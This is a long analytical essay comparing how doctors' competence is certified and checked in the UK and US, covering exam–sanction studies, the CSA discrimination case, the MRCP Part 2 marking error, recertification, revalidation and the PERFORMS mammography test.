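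The change is bigger than the wording suggests. Under the old test, an experienced surgeon from abroad had to match the UK curriculum. The Royal College of Pathologists' *General Medical Council introduces the Portfolio Pathway* explains that applicants now address the curriculum's high-level outcomes. These are broad statements of what a specialist can do, similar to the entrustable activities of American surgery. Applicants still apply to the GMC, so the regulator stays in charge of both routes.

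The rules don't show whether doctors who join the specialist register by portfolio do as well as doctors with a CCT. It would be worth comparing the two groups to test how much the approved programme adds to experience gained elsewhere.

### What the examinations predict

Much of the British research, including a long series of studies by the psychologist Chris McManus, compares candidates' results in one examination with their results in later ones. Candidates perform consistently, which McLachlan attributes to stable traits such as cognitive ability and conscientiousness. The consistency is strong enough to help detect leaks. In 2017 the Federation noticed that one group had done much better on Part 2 than their Part 1 results suggested, and traced this to questions that had leaked into commercial study materials. But consistent examination results are only weak evidence of how well these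 doctors treat patients.

Researchers have also compared examination marks with ARCP outcomes, including marks in the surgical colleges' membership examination. This comparison is partly circular, because trainees must pass certain examinations by certain dates and an ARCP panel can hold back a trainee for failing one.

The largest British study to compare examination marks with an outside measure is *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, by Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018). They linked first-attempt marks in the MRCP(UK) and the GPs' equivalent, the MRCGP, to sanctions that appeared on the GMC's register between 2008 and 2017, ranging from a warning to removal from the register. Between 1% and 1.5% of the doctors who took each examination had a sanction.

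For each examination considered separately, a mark one standard deviation higher was associated with 44% to 50% lower odds of a sanction. The study's headline finding was that candidates at the 2.5th percentile were about 12 times as likely to be sanctioned as those at the 97.5th. For the GPs' practical examination, the fitted model implies that about 4% of doctors at the 2.5th percentile had a sanction, compared with 0.3% at the 97.5th.

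| Examination | Doctors | Odds ratio per standard deviation, other parts held constant | How far sanctioned doctors scored below others (standard deviations) | Same gap, averaged within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCGP written | 27,561 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| MRCGP practical | 17,365 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| MRCP Part 1 (written) | 37,358 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MRCP Part 2 (written) | 28,285 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
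| MRCP PACES (practical) | 27,040 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Wakeford and colleagues concluded that practical examinations predict sanctions better than written ones. The third column supports this conclusion, but practical examinations have no advantage in the last column, which compares sanctioned doctors with others of the same sex and place of training and, for UK graduates, the same broad ethnic group.

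This is probably because doctors who trained abroad score especially low on the practical examinations and also receive more sanctions. The model behind the third column included only the examination marks, so its estimate for the practical examination could reflect a difference that is due to place of training. The within-group averages are rough, since some groups had fewer than 20 sanctioned doctors, but they are reason enough not to treat this study as proof that a practical test adds much.

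The link between marks and sanctions remains under the same check. Sanctioned doctors had lower average marks in every group and on every examination. For the three parts of the MRCP, a mark one standard deviation higher was associated with 30% to 32% lower odds of a sanction, after adjusting for background and time since qualification. The log odds of a sanction fell in a straight line as marks rose, much as complaints did in Canada, so there was no natural pass mark. Even so, the same improvement in marks reduces the risk most for the lowest scorers. On the GPs' practical examination, moving a doctor from two standard deviations below average to one below would cut the risk by about two percentage points, while the same step at the top would cut it by about a quarter of a point.

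Being investigated might itself lower a doctor's marks, so Wakeford and colleagues checked the dates to rule this out. Of the 424 sanctioned doctors who had taken MRCP Part 1, 292 sat it at least two years before the sanction, and their marks were just as low. The researchers conclude that poor examination performance causes sanctions, but the dates don't establish this, because a careless doctor may both revise badly and behave badly. McManus, a co-author, has been an adviser to the MRCP(UK), though neither he nor the colleges decide whom the GMC sanctions.

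### Sanctions for what?

International graduates usually have to pass the GMC's two-part PLAB test before they can work in the UK. Tiffin, Paton and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting fitness to practise events in international medical graduates*, followed 27,330 doctors who had passed it. The GMC had sanctioned 210 of them by the end of the study. Each extra mark at the first attempt was associated with a lower risk of sanction, by 1% for the written part (interval 0% to 2%) and 6% for the practical part (3% to 9%). The two figures aren't comparable, because the parts use different scales and one mark is a small step on the 200-question written paper.

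Doctors who needed many attempts were also at higher risk of sanction, and the GMC was about to limit candidates to four attempts at each part. Tiffin and colleagues estimated that this limit would have prevented only about two sanctions every five years in the whole group. Doctors who scored higher for spoken English were more likely to receive a sanction, a surprising result that should make readers cautious about the others.

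Only 12 of the sanctions were for purely clinical reasons, and concerns about honesty were the most common reason. Like US licence actions, these sanctions are therefore weak evidence about clinical competence. The register data that Wakeford and colleagues used did not include detailed reasons.

*The GP tests of competence assessment*, which is closer to clinical work, found that among GPs already under GMC investigation, those who left the register had scored worse on tests of knowledge and clinical skill than those who stayed. But the tests are part of the evidence in such cases, so a low score can help cause the outcome it appears to predict.

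There is very little evidence on whether examination results predict patient outcomes. McLachlan cites evidence linking the results to later clinical performance and patient care, but Wakeford and colleagues, surveying the field in 2018, knew of only one study that compared examination marks with patient outcomes, and it was American. A UK study is not obviously harder to do, since the NHS records deaths and complications, the colleges hold the marks, and every doctor has a single GMC number that could link the two.

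### Who fails the GP examination

Until 2020, GPs took a practical examination called the Clinical Skills Assessment (CSA), in which they saw 13 patients played by actors. Whitaker (2014) gave the first-attempt pass rates as roughly 94% for white British doctors, about 75% for British doctors from ethnic minorities and just over half for doctors who had qualified abroad. Aneez Esmail and Chris Roberts reported in the *BMJ* in 2013 that the gap between white and minority candidates remained after they adjusted for other factors, including marks on the written paper. Many doctors suspected prejudice because examiners could see and hear the candidates.

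Wakeford and colleagues published average marks by sex, ethnicity and place of training, so the CSA can be compared with the computer-marked written paper. The table combines men and women and leaves out the few doctors with sanctions. Zero is the average mark of all candidates.

| Group | Written paper | CSA |
|---|---|---|
| White UK graduates | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Ethnic minority UK graduates | −0.09 | 0.00 |
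| Graduates from outside the UK | −0.69 | −1.00 |

Among UK graduates the gap is about half a standard deviation on both the computer-marked examination and the one marked by examiners who see the candidate. This makes prejudice in the examination room a less likely explanation, though the two gaps could have different causes and be the same size by coincidence.

It also fits what Esmail and Roberts found. Marks on the written paper only loosely predict marks on the practical one, so adjusting for written marks removes only part of any difference. If the correlation within each group were 0.5, about half of the CSA gap would remain after adjustment, even with perfectly fair examiners.

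For doctors from abroad, by contrast, the gap with white UK graduates grows from 1.1 standard deviations on the written paper to 1.5 on the CSA. Something about the practical examination put them at a further disadvantage, perhaps language, an unfamiliar style of consultation or the examiners. Tiffin and colleagues cite a detailed linguistic study of CSA candidates that pointed to subtle differences in culture and communication, and add that nobody has comprehensively ruled out racial discrimination.

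A pass mark also makes differences look bigger. McLachlan notes that a 2% difference in marks can become a 5% or 10% difference in pass rates when many candidates score close to the pass mark.

### The 2014 court case

The British Association of Physicians of Indian Origin (BAPIO) took the Royal College of General Practitioners and the GMC to the High Court. According to *Licensing exams in general practice*, BAPIO claimed that the CSA discriminated both directly and indirectly against minority and overseas candidates, and that the college and the GMC had neglected their duty as public bodies to promote equality. Mr Justice Mitting dismissed all three claims in April 2014.

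Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of race. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts some groups at a disadvantage. The law allows this if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The judge accepted that the CSA was a proportionate way of protecting patients, so unequal pass rates alone did not make it unlawful.

The judge still said that BAPIO had won "if not a legal victory, then a moral success" (Dyer, 2014, *RCGP is cleared of ethnic discrimination in clinical skills assessment*). He also warned that if the college failed to act and someone challenged it again, "it may well be held to have breached its duty" (Pulse, *Where next for the MRCGP exam?*).

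An examiner who has to defend a test in this way needs evidence that it measures something the job requires. In every group, doctors with low marks were more likely to be sanctioned later. This finding helps, although it came four years after the judgment. But sanctions may carry the same bias that critics see in the examination, because employers and patients decide whom to report to the GMC and may be quicker to report overseas doctors. Comparing doctors within each group avoids most of this problem.

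During the pandemic the college replaced the CSA with recordings of real consultations, and in 2023 it switched to simulated consultations held online. It also changed its limit on attempts, so that trainees who started from August 2023 may sit each examination up to six times, according to the law firm Leigh Day. In 2024 the High Court ruled against the college in the case of a trainee who had learned of a disability only after failing. The college's policy was neither to cancel failed attempts nor to allow extra ones in that situation, which the court found irrational (DAC Beachcroft's *High Court finds Royal College exam policy irrational*).

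Group differences extend beyond this examination. *GMC warns of persistent inequalities in medical training* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reported in November that the gap in how prepared new doctors feel for practice is widening.

### When the examiner gets it wrong

In February 2025 the Federation announced that it had sent the wrong result to 283 of the 1,451 doctors who sat MRCP Part 2 in September 2023. It had told 222 that they had passed when they had failed, and 61 that they had failed when they had passed.

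McLachlan, who had also co-written the PLAB study, investigated. For security, the Federation withheld the correct answers from the company that delivered the examination online. The company's software needed an answer for every question, so the Federation entered option A throughout. Someone at the Federation was supposed to delete these dummy answers when the results came back. This time the staff member added the correct answers without deleting the dummies, so the computer accepted both A and the right answer for about 80% of the questions.

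The marking error raised the marks of everyone who sat the paper online in the UK. Candidates at overseas test centres were marked correctly, but the Federation calculates the pass mark from UK results, so the inflated marks raised it slightly. All 61 doctors who were wrongly failed had sat the examination abroad.

The pass rate for UK graduates was 96%, three standard deviations above the 81% average of the previous ten sittings, and the chair of the examination board queried it. The statistical staff remembered the leak of 2017, checked for another, found none and told the chair that the result was normal variation. Comparing how strong and weak candidates did on each question would have exposed the error, because the usual gap between them had shrunk sharply now that guessing A earned marks. The Federation did not routinely calculate that gap. It found the mistake by accident 17 months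 later, while looking into a different one.

An earlier error occurred in 2022, when an old scanner broke down after a PACES examination and staff read the marks aloud for others to type in. As a result, 269 candidates received wrong marks, and 11 of them received the wrong result. The manufacturer had already warned that it could no longer service the scanner. McLachlan attributes the root cause to how the colleges ran the Federation: they controlled its spending and shared its surplus, and investment in safer systems came late. Three people processed the results, and nobody outside the Federation checked them before release.

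The 222 doctors had to take Part 2 again. The Federation refunded their fees, offered free resits and removed the failed attempt from their records. The Royal College of Physicians' *Update on MRCP(UK) Part 2 examination 2023/03* also lists up to £500 towards the cost of study. Doctors who had already started higher specialty training could stay once their supervisors confirmed that they and their patients were safe. Those still applying lost their place in that round of interviews but were promised an interview after they passed.

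The same missing pass stopped one doctor's career for months, while another carried on because a supervisor vouched for them. This is hard to defend as a patient safety measure. In *UKRDC response to publication of review into MRCP(UK) Part 2 written examination*, Singh and Sharma (2026) complained on behalf of the doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA), that McLachlan had not criticised the decision to withdraw the applicants. McLachlan did suggest a gentler rule for the future. If an examiner discovered such an error within a year, the doctors would resit. Between one and three years, they would prove their knowledge in smaller tests at times that suit them. After three years, a review of their practice would replace the examination.

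The Federation had also accidentally created something close to an experiment on whether failing an examination makes doctors safer. For 17 months, 222 doctors worked as though they had passed, and researchers could compare them with doctors who had the same true marks at other sittings and were told to study again. But the group is far too small for this comparison, because at the sanction rate Wakeford and colleagues found among Part 2 candidates, about two of the 222 would ever be sanctioned.

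McLachlan made 22 recommendations, including a committee to oversee quality and a proper review of results before release. In its first progress report, *Update on the McLachlan report*, the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians counted seven as complete, 13 as under way and two as pending.

### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The government and NHS England are reviewing the whole system of postgraduate medical training. The first stage, led by Chris Whitty and Stephen Powis, drew more than 8,000 responses and ended in October 2025 with 11 recommendations. NHS England's *England's leading doctors set out medical training recommendations* (2025) lists the priorities as more flexible training, better recognition of doctors outside formal programmes, fewer bottlenecks and stronger teams. Pickover's *Quarter of training doctors feel prepared for next step in their career* (2026) reports a Royal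 College of Physicians survey of more than 1,000 resident doctors, in which only 26% felt prepared for the next step in their career.

In 2025, 15,723 UK-trained and 25,257 overseas-trained doctors competed for 12,833 specialty training posts, according to the UK government's *Medical Training (Prioritisation) Bill* (2026). The bill became law in March 2026 and gives priority to graduates of UK medical schools and certain other applicants. Average examination marks differ by place of training, but the two groups' marks overlap a great deal, so a doctor's own marks are a better guide to ability than where the doctor qualified.

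Jane Dacre, a former president of the Royal College of Physicians, chairs the second stage. Her interim report in December 2026 recommended longer rotations under a single employer and questioned the distinction between formal training posts and jobs that hospitals create themselves, according to *Resident doctors should have longer rotations and move less, review says* (Pye, 2026). Her report argues that learning does not depend on having an official training number. If that view prevails, more doctors may reach the register on evidence of what they can do, as portfolio applicants already must.

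The BMA replied that blurring the line "raises real concerns", and that the report had ignored how far training has "narrowed around isolated tasks and checklists". The two sides disagree about which evidence of competence to trust, and neither has British data on patients to support its position. Eight working groups, including one on curricula and one on career progression, are due to produce proposals by April 2027, according to NHS Employers' *Medical Education and Training Review* (2026).

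## Renewing a doctor's credential: US recertification and UK revalidation

A US board certificate and a UK CCT both record what a doctor could do at the end of training, often in their early thirties. Most doctors then practise for another 30 years, while treatments change and some skills fade, so both countries want doctors to renew. (A credential for AI evaluators would go out of date much faster, because evaluation methods change within months.) American boards mostly test what doctors know, while in the UK a colleague reviews each doctor's work once a year. The best studies have not found that either requirement makes patients safer, although they could easily have missed a small benefit.

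### Lifelong and ten-year certificates

ABIM certificates used to last for life. The board offered voluntary recertification from 1969, but *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* (Peri and Eisenberg, 2025) reports that fewer than 10% of eligible doctors took it up. From 1990 ABIM issued certificates that expired after ten years, but internists who already held a lifetime certificate could keep it without sitting another examination.

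The change created a natural experiment, in which circumstances sort similar people into groups almost at random. Whether a doctor certified in 1989 or 1991 depended mostly on when they finished training. Comparing doctors who choose to renew with those who don't reveals little about the effect of renewal, because those who renew are probably keener.

*Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2014) compared internists certified before the requirement began with those certified after. Among Medicare patients these doctors treated in 2001, the study counted avoidable hospital admissions, meaning admissions for conditions that good outpatient care can often control.

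| | Certified 1989, lifelong | Certified 1991, had to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 974 | 956 |
| Patients | 69,830 | 84,215 |
| Avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, 1999–2000 | 37.0 | 37.9 |
| Avoidable admissions per 1,000 patients a year, 2002–2005 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| Healthcare costs per patient a year, 1999–2000 | $5,133 | $5,157 |
| Healthcare costs per patient a year, 2002–2005 | $7,793 | $7,633 |

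Admissions rose steeply in both groups, presumably because the same patients were getting older. If renewal helped, admissions should have risen less among patients of the doctors who had to renew. After adjustment, those patients had 0.1 more avoidable admissions per 1,000 a year than expected, with an interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more.

That makes a reduction of more than about 3% unlikely, but a realistic effect would probably be smaller. In Gray's later study of hospitalists, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 3% fewer deaths. If preparing for renewal raised the average internist's knowledge by a third of a standard deviation, and admissions responded as deaths did, there would be about 1% fewer admissions, or 0.6 per 1,000. The earlier study could not have detected that. In an interview, *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health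 Care Costs* (2014), the researchers said the results "neither rule out nor support" an effect on quality. This slightly understates the results, which do rule out a large effect on avoidable admissions.

Gray's team may also have missed part of any benefit, because doctors may have done some of their studying during the baseline period. *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* (Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi, 2015) reports that, under ABIM's older rules, 73% of enrolled doctors did nothing towards renewal until the ninth year of their certificate. For doctors certified in 1991, the ninth year was around 2000, which Gray's team counted as part of the baseline.

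Annual costs per patient rose by $167 less (interval $64 to $271) if the doctor had to renew. Avoidable admissions did not fall, so the saving must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from fewer tests or referrals, which could mean either less waste or less necessary care.

### The Veterans Affairs study

*Association Between Physician Time-Unlimited vs Time-Limited Internal Medicine Board Certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014), a second comparison in the same issue of *JAMA*, examined primary care in four hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where 71 internists had ten-year certificates and 34 had lifelong ones. It found no significant difference between the two groups on ten measures, such as blood pressure control and screening for bowel cancer.

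Some of the study's estimates are very imprecise because one group had only 34 doctors, even though the study covered 68,213 patients. For aspirin after a heart attack, Hayes and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.58 to 1.68. If 80% of heart attack patients in one group took aspirin, the share in the other could be from 70% to 87%. The interval for bowel cancer screening is much narrower, from 0.89 to 1.01. If 75% of one group's patients had been screened, the other group's figure would be between about 73% and 75%.

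The design is also weaker than Gray's. The doctors with lifelong certificates had all certified before 1990 and those with ten-year certificates from 1990 on, so the comparison is partly between older and younger doctors. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for years since certification, but the two groups do not overlap on that measure, so the adjustment depends on assumptions about how experience affects care. The ten-year group also included doctors who had not yet had to renew, such as an internist who certified in 2005, seven years before the study began.

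### The internists' revolt

In 2014, the year both papers appeared, ABIM made renewal more demanding. Besides passing the ten-year examination, internists now had to earn 100 points every five years instead of every ten, and complete an activity that counted towards them every two years. They also had to complete modules on patient safety and on what their patients thought of them. Fees for a subspecialist rose from $1,840 to $2,560 per ten-year cycle. ABIM planned to list doctors with lifelong certificates who stayed out of the programme as "not meeting MOC requirements" (maintenance of certification). Many took this as a threat to a certificate they had been told was permanent.

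More than 19,000 people signed an online petition against the changes. *Board Certification* (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, 2017) describes the internists as having been in "open revolt".

Sandhu and colleagues, who did not work for ABIM, estimated that the programme would cost internists and subspecialists an average of $23,607 each over ten years, ranging from $16,725 for general internists to $40,495 for specialists in cancer and blood diseases. Fees made up a tenth of this, and the rest was the value of the doctors' time. Across all doctors, the programme would take about 33 million hours and cost $5.7 billion, including the value of that time. ABIM's own estimate of $200 to $400 a year left out the doctors' time.

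Nobody had measured how long doctors spent on renewal, so Sandhu and colleagues took the midpoint of ABIM's own range of 5 to 20 hours a year for the modules and assumed three times as much work in an examination year. If the modules took 20 hours a year, the total cost would be $8.4 billion. The average cost per doctor is only slightly more than 1% of a typical doctor's salary, which is a lot for a programme without proven benefits but still manageable.

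If Gray's saving of $167 per patient were real, it would far exceed these costs. Doctors in the study had about 88 sampled patients each, so the saving comes to nearly $15,000 per doctor a year. Sandhu and colleagues calculated that the programme needed to save only $2,692 per doctor a year to pay for itself. But they warned against applying the older result to the 2015 programme, which had different requirements and covered different doctors. Costs were also a secondary outcome in Gray's study, and a surprising secondary result needs to be replicated before it can justify spending $5.7 billion.

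On 3 February 2015, ABIM's president, Richard Baron, wrote to internists that the board "clearly got it wrong" and had launched programmes that were not ready (ABIM, 2015). The ASCO Post's *ABIM President Richard J. Baron, MD, Announces Immediate Changes* lists the requirements ABIM suspended for at least two years, which covered patient safety, patients' views and assessment of the doctor's own practice. ABIM also dropped the wording about lifelong certificates, but kept the higher fees and the points total. The suspended requirements dealt most directly with how doctors treat patients, so the revolt pushed recertification back towards testing knowledge.

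Samuel Silver, a doctor, told Healio (2015) that he was surprised and pleased by the apology, and called ABIM's earlier responses "particularly tone-deaf". By then the critics had their own board, the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), whose launch in January was led by Paul Teirstein, chief of cardiology at Scripps Clinic in California. NBPAS requires an earlier certificate from a traditional board and continuing education, but no new examination. Competition between boards may keep fees down, but because doctors choose and pay their board, it also gives boards a reason to require less of them. Hospitals and insurers can prevent this by refusing the easier certificate, if they know which one is easier.

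Some doctors challenged renewal requirements in court. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons sued the American Board of Medical Specialties, alleging unfair trade practices, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2021. In *Kenney v. American Board of Internal Medicine*, decided the same year, four internists argued that ABIM illegally forced doctors who had bought an initial certificate to buy a separate product, its renewal. A different appeals court rejected the claim because it regarded the two as a single product. Both rulings concerned competition law, and neither court had to decide whether renewal improves care.

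### The boards' reply

ABIM defends renewal mainly by arguing that doctors who do well on its renewal tests also give their patients better care. Its 2025 announcement lists links between test scores and deaths, costs, quality of care and disciplinary action. These studies show that knowledgeable doctors do better, which few critics deny. But the critics doubt that requiring doctors to renew improves them, and a doctor who would have scored well anyway gains nothing from having to take the test.

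*Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* comes closer to the disputed question. It compares 1,260 internists who first certified in 1991 on standard measures of care, according to whether they were still certified 20 years later. All of them had to renew to stay certified, so the comparison has the selection problem that the 1990 change had solved. Those who let their certificates lapse may have been less conscientious, or close to retirement.

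ABIM cites Gray's study in its public case for recertification. NBPAS lists the VA study (Hayes and colleagues), from the same issue of *JAMA*, on its website, where Teirstein comments that it "completely and simply supports our position" that renewal has no effect on the quality of care. The study can't support so strong a claim, because its confidence intervals are compatible with a benefit on most of the ten measures.

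Reviews can overstate or understate the evidence for recertification. Peri and Eisenberg write that patients of recertified cardiologists have a 19% lower death rate, and that only 16 of 33 studies found that renewal was associated with better outcomes. These figures match the heart attack study by Norcini, Lipner and Kimball and the literature review by Sharp and colleagues, both of which the commentary cites. Both papers studied whether doctors were certified at all, and neither tested renewal.

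### The Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment

Critics also complained that a long examination every ten years encouraged cramming, and that doctors had to answer from memory when in practice they look things up. In 2022 ABIM introduced an alternative that meets both objections, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA). Doctors who choose it receive up to 30 questions every quarter, or up to 600 over five years, and answer them online with books open. They learn immediately whether each answer was right and why. From the second year they also get progress reports that compare them with other doctors and show where they are weak. At the end of the five years ABIM decides whether they have passed, and the first of these decisions are due around the end of 2026.

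Doctors say they learn from the LKA. *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning* (Gray, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,649 endocrinologists who had chosen the LKA, of whom 62% replied. Of those who replied, 95% said they had learned something while answering questions, and 54% of those seeing patients said they had changed their care or planned to. Among doctors with progress reports, 77% of the lowest-scoring quarter said the feedback had made them study more, compared with 60% of the highest-scoring quarter, but the lowest scorers were no more likely to report changing how they treated patients. Nobody checked whether any of the reported changes took place, and six of the seven authors work for ABIM.

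Better evidence comes from a 2025 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, also led by ABIM's Bradley Gray. It covered more than 4,000 hospitalists who took part in the LKA in 2022 and 2023, and more than 260,000 hospital stays by their Medicare patients. Patients of the top-scoring quarter of doctors were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays (ABIM, *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions*, 2025). Readmissions within seven days were 5% lower, or 3.1 fewer per 1,000 stays. As in the 2024 study of the initial examination, the researchers compared doctors working in the same hospital (ABIM, 2025).

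The relative difference in deaths is 8%, the same as Gray and colleagues found for the initial examination, which is reassuring about both results. But in this study the patient outcomes came before the test. The researchers compared each doctor's score from the first year of the LKA with what had happened to that doctor's patients in the previous two years. The study shows that scores and outcomes are associated, but it did not test whether scores predict later outcomes, and the LKA cannot have improved care that doctors gave before they took it. ABIM's announcement therefore goes too far in describing the study as assessing the "prognostic implications" of scores for patients.

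This matters because doctors' work could affect their scores. A hospitalist who has spent two years on a busy ward with good colleagues may learn things there that help on the exam. The patients in the study also fell ill between about 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic may be why about 5% of them died within a week, compared with 3.5% in the earlier study, and it makes those years an odd basis for judging doctors. ABIM could easily test whether the same scores predict patient deaths in the years that followed.

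Another reason to repeat the study is that doctors may consult anything except another person when answering the questions. Gray and colleagues note that this includes AI tools, and they acknowledge the risk that doctors could perform well without really learning the material. In 2022 few doctors had a tool that could answer such questions for them, and now most do. A high score may therefore be weaker evidence of what a doctor knows than it was for the study's participants. This would matter less if doctors used the same tools with their patients, but somebody would have to check that they do.

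### How UK revalidation works

The UK began revalidation in December 2012. A doctor who refuses to take part loses their licence to practise, whereas a US internist who refuses to recertify loses only their board certificate.

UK revalidation is based on appraisal rather than an examination. Doctors collect six kinds of information about their work, including feedback from patients and colleagues, complaints, and reviews of cases that went wrong. Once a year they discuss it with an appraiser, usually another doctor, and agree on a plan for what to learn next. For doctors still in specialty training, the Annual Review of Competence Progression (ARCP) takes the place of appraisal.

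The result goes to a responsible officer, a senior doctor the employer must appoint by law. Usually every five years, the officer reviews the appraisals and anything else the organisation knows about the doctor, such as unresolved complaints. The officer can then recommend that the GMC renew the licence or defer the decision, or can report that the doctor has not engaged with the process. The GMC makes the final decision.

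None of these options is a finding that the doctor is incompetent. A responsible officer with serious concerns refers the doctor to the GMC's separate fitness-to-practise procedures. According to *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (Archer, Cameron and colleagues, 2018), by November 2017 the GMC had approved recommendations to revalidate 184,101 doctors and deferred 42,561 for lack of evidence. It had withdrawn 3,840 licences, all because the doctors had failed to engage with the process.

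Deferral was more common among women, younger doctors and doctors from ethnic minorities. Some of this difference is unrelated to performance, because deferral covers both doctors on parental leave and doctors who have failed to collect the evidence. Some responsible officers wanted more options so that they could distinguish these cases.

### Shipman

Harold Shipman, a GP near Manchester, murdered more than 200 of his patients. The GMC was already planning revalidation when the public inquiry into the murders published its fifth report in December 2004, though many doctors believe that revalidation exists to stop another Shipman. According to the *BMJ* article *The path to safer patients*, the inquiry's chair, Dame Janet Smith, found little to praise in the GMC's proposals and concluded that it was still putting doctors first. A revised scheme began eight years later.

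Dame Janet did not think that better GMC procedures would have prevented Shipman's later crimes. In its reply to the inquiry, the UK government agreed that no system could fully protect against someone so devious. Doctors have made the same point, including a psychiatrist who told Archer, Cameron and colleagues that "Shipman would have ticked all the boxes and sailed through the process".

Revalidation would almost certainly not have caught Harold Shipman, the GP who murdered his patients. Appraisal depends on information that the doctor collects, so a murderer would leave out the murders, and some doctors could choose their own appraiser. But this is a weak objection to revalidation as a check on ordinary competence, because most doctors who fall behind are not trying to hide it. The government's other responses to the Shipman Inquiry, on controlled drugs, coroners and the scrutiny of death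 certificates, were much better suited to catching a doctor like him because they don't rely on the doctor's own account.

Appraisal seems to find few struggling doctors either. *Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England and its impact* (Archer, Bloor and colleagues, 2018), a second evaluation, included about 100 closed cases of concern about GPs. Most had begun with a patient's complaint, and appraisal had rarely revealed the problem. Some interviewees were reluctant to use appraisal to find struggling doctors, because doctors will talk frankly about their mistakes only if the conversation is safe. About half of the cases ended with advice to discuss the matter at the doctor's next appraisal, but nobody could check whether this happened.

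### What the evaluations found

UMbRELLA, a group of universities and medical bodies, carried out the larger evaluation with GMC funding. Over three years, Archer, Cameron and colleagues analysed records of nearly 281,000 doctors, ran eight surveys and recorded 44 appraisals. In the main survey, 42% of doctors said their latest appraisal had led them to change something about their practice, behaviour or learning. Most of the changes they described were to their courses and reading, though one surgeon reported altering a technique and reducing blood loss. Most doctors who made no changes said none were needed.

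Doctors were sceptical about the wider benefits. Only 30% disagreed with the statement that revalidation would not improve standards, and 46% thought it would fail to identify doctors in difficulty any earlier. Employers' referrals to the GMC rose before revalidation began, then fell back to their pre-2009 level. The researchers found no statistical evidence that employers were referring fewer doctors because they had dealt with problems sooner. Una Lane, the GMC's director of registration and revalidation, replied that these were "still early days" and that most doctors now had regular appraisals (GMC).

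The Department of Health funded the second evaluation, which tested whether revalidation improved patient outcomes. Archer, Bloor and colleagues used English hospital records from 2008 to 2015 for six conditions and operations, including heart attack, pneumonia and hip replacement. Consultants went through revalidation at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from the general improvement in hospital care. They found no effect on quality of care, measured mainly by deaths and readmissions, even among consultants who had performed poorly before.

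This design was better than simply comparing the years before and after 2012, but the effect may have been tiny. In its case for revalidation, the Department of Health assumed that 3.7 million patients would each gain the equivalent of half a day in good health. If an avoided death gives a patient five more healthy years, that gain equals one avoided death in about 3,650 patients. This is a tenth of the difference between top-quarter and bottom-quarter hospitalists in Gray's 2024 study, and routine hospital data would not show it. The researchers fairly concluded that they could not show revalidation to be cost-effective, but their results do not establish that it is ineffective.

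The study did find that more consultants left. It followed 19,334 consultants from 2009 to 2016, and 3,452 of them stopped clinical work. At any given time, consultants waiting for their first recommendation were 2.3 times as likely to stop as they had been before revalidation applied to them. They were 1.9 times as likely after a positive recommendation and 3.5 times as likely after a deferral or a report of non-engagement. Retirement plans probably explain part of this pattern, since a consultant who is about to leave has little reason to finish the paperwork. Anything else that led consultants to leave after 2012 would also have raised all three figures.

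Losing some consultants might even help patients if the weaker ones left. Archer, Bloor and colleagues compared death rates between the patients of consultants who left and the patients of those who stayed. No difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, although they state in their conclusions that the rates differed significantly.

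## Tests with known answers: breast-screening readers and AI auditing teams

Appraisal rarely reveals a struggling doctor, partly because it relies on evidence that the doctor collects. The UK's breast-screening programme checks its staff more directly, by requiring everyone who reads its mammograms (X-rays of the breast) to regularly examine images whose diagnoses the organisers already know. AI researchers have begun to test auditors in a similar way, by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it. Scores on the breast-screening test weakly predict how readers perform in real screening. The AI exercises are newer and much smaller, and apparently no study has tested whether people who do well in one are better at auditing real models.

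### Looking for rare faults

A mammogram reader and an AI auditor both search for something that is usually absent. In English screening between 2013 and 2016, readers typically recalled about 53 of every 1,000 women for further tests and detected cancer in about eight. Two readers examine each woman's images, and about half the readers are radiographers or other trained staff rather than radiologists.

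Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall for further tests. A reader who recalls everyone has perfect sensitivity, so a fair test has to measure both. Among 1,000 women, eight of whom have cancer, a reader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity finds about seven of the cancers but also recalls about 50 women without cancer, so only one recalled woman in eight has cancer. In a test where a third of the cases are cancers, nine in ten of the same reader's recalls would be right.

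The UK programme requires each reader to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year. US federal rules require 960 over two years, or about 480 a year. At the English detection rate, a reader would find about 39 cancers in 5,000 women and fewer than four in 480. Minimum volumes guarantee some practice but do not show whether a reader is competent.

### How PERFORMS works

The UK's test is called Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening, or PERFORMS, and has run for more than 30 years. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes a compulsory scheme in which readers assess a set of 60 cases twice a year. About a third of the cases are cancers, so the two sets contain around 40 cancers, roughly as many as a reader would detect in a year at the minimum workload.

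The answers are unusually reliable. A biopsy has confirmed every cancer, and the organisers count a case as normal only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, was normal too. A panel of ten radiologists, each with at least 20 years' experience, helps choose the cases.

Readers record their findings online, and at the end of the set they learn what they missed and why. Later they see how they compare with readers nationally. If a reader scores far below the rest, the organisers alert both the reader and the regional quality assurance office. This can lead to a review of the reader's work or more training.

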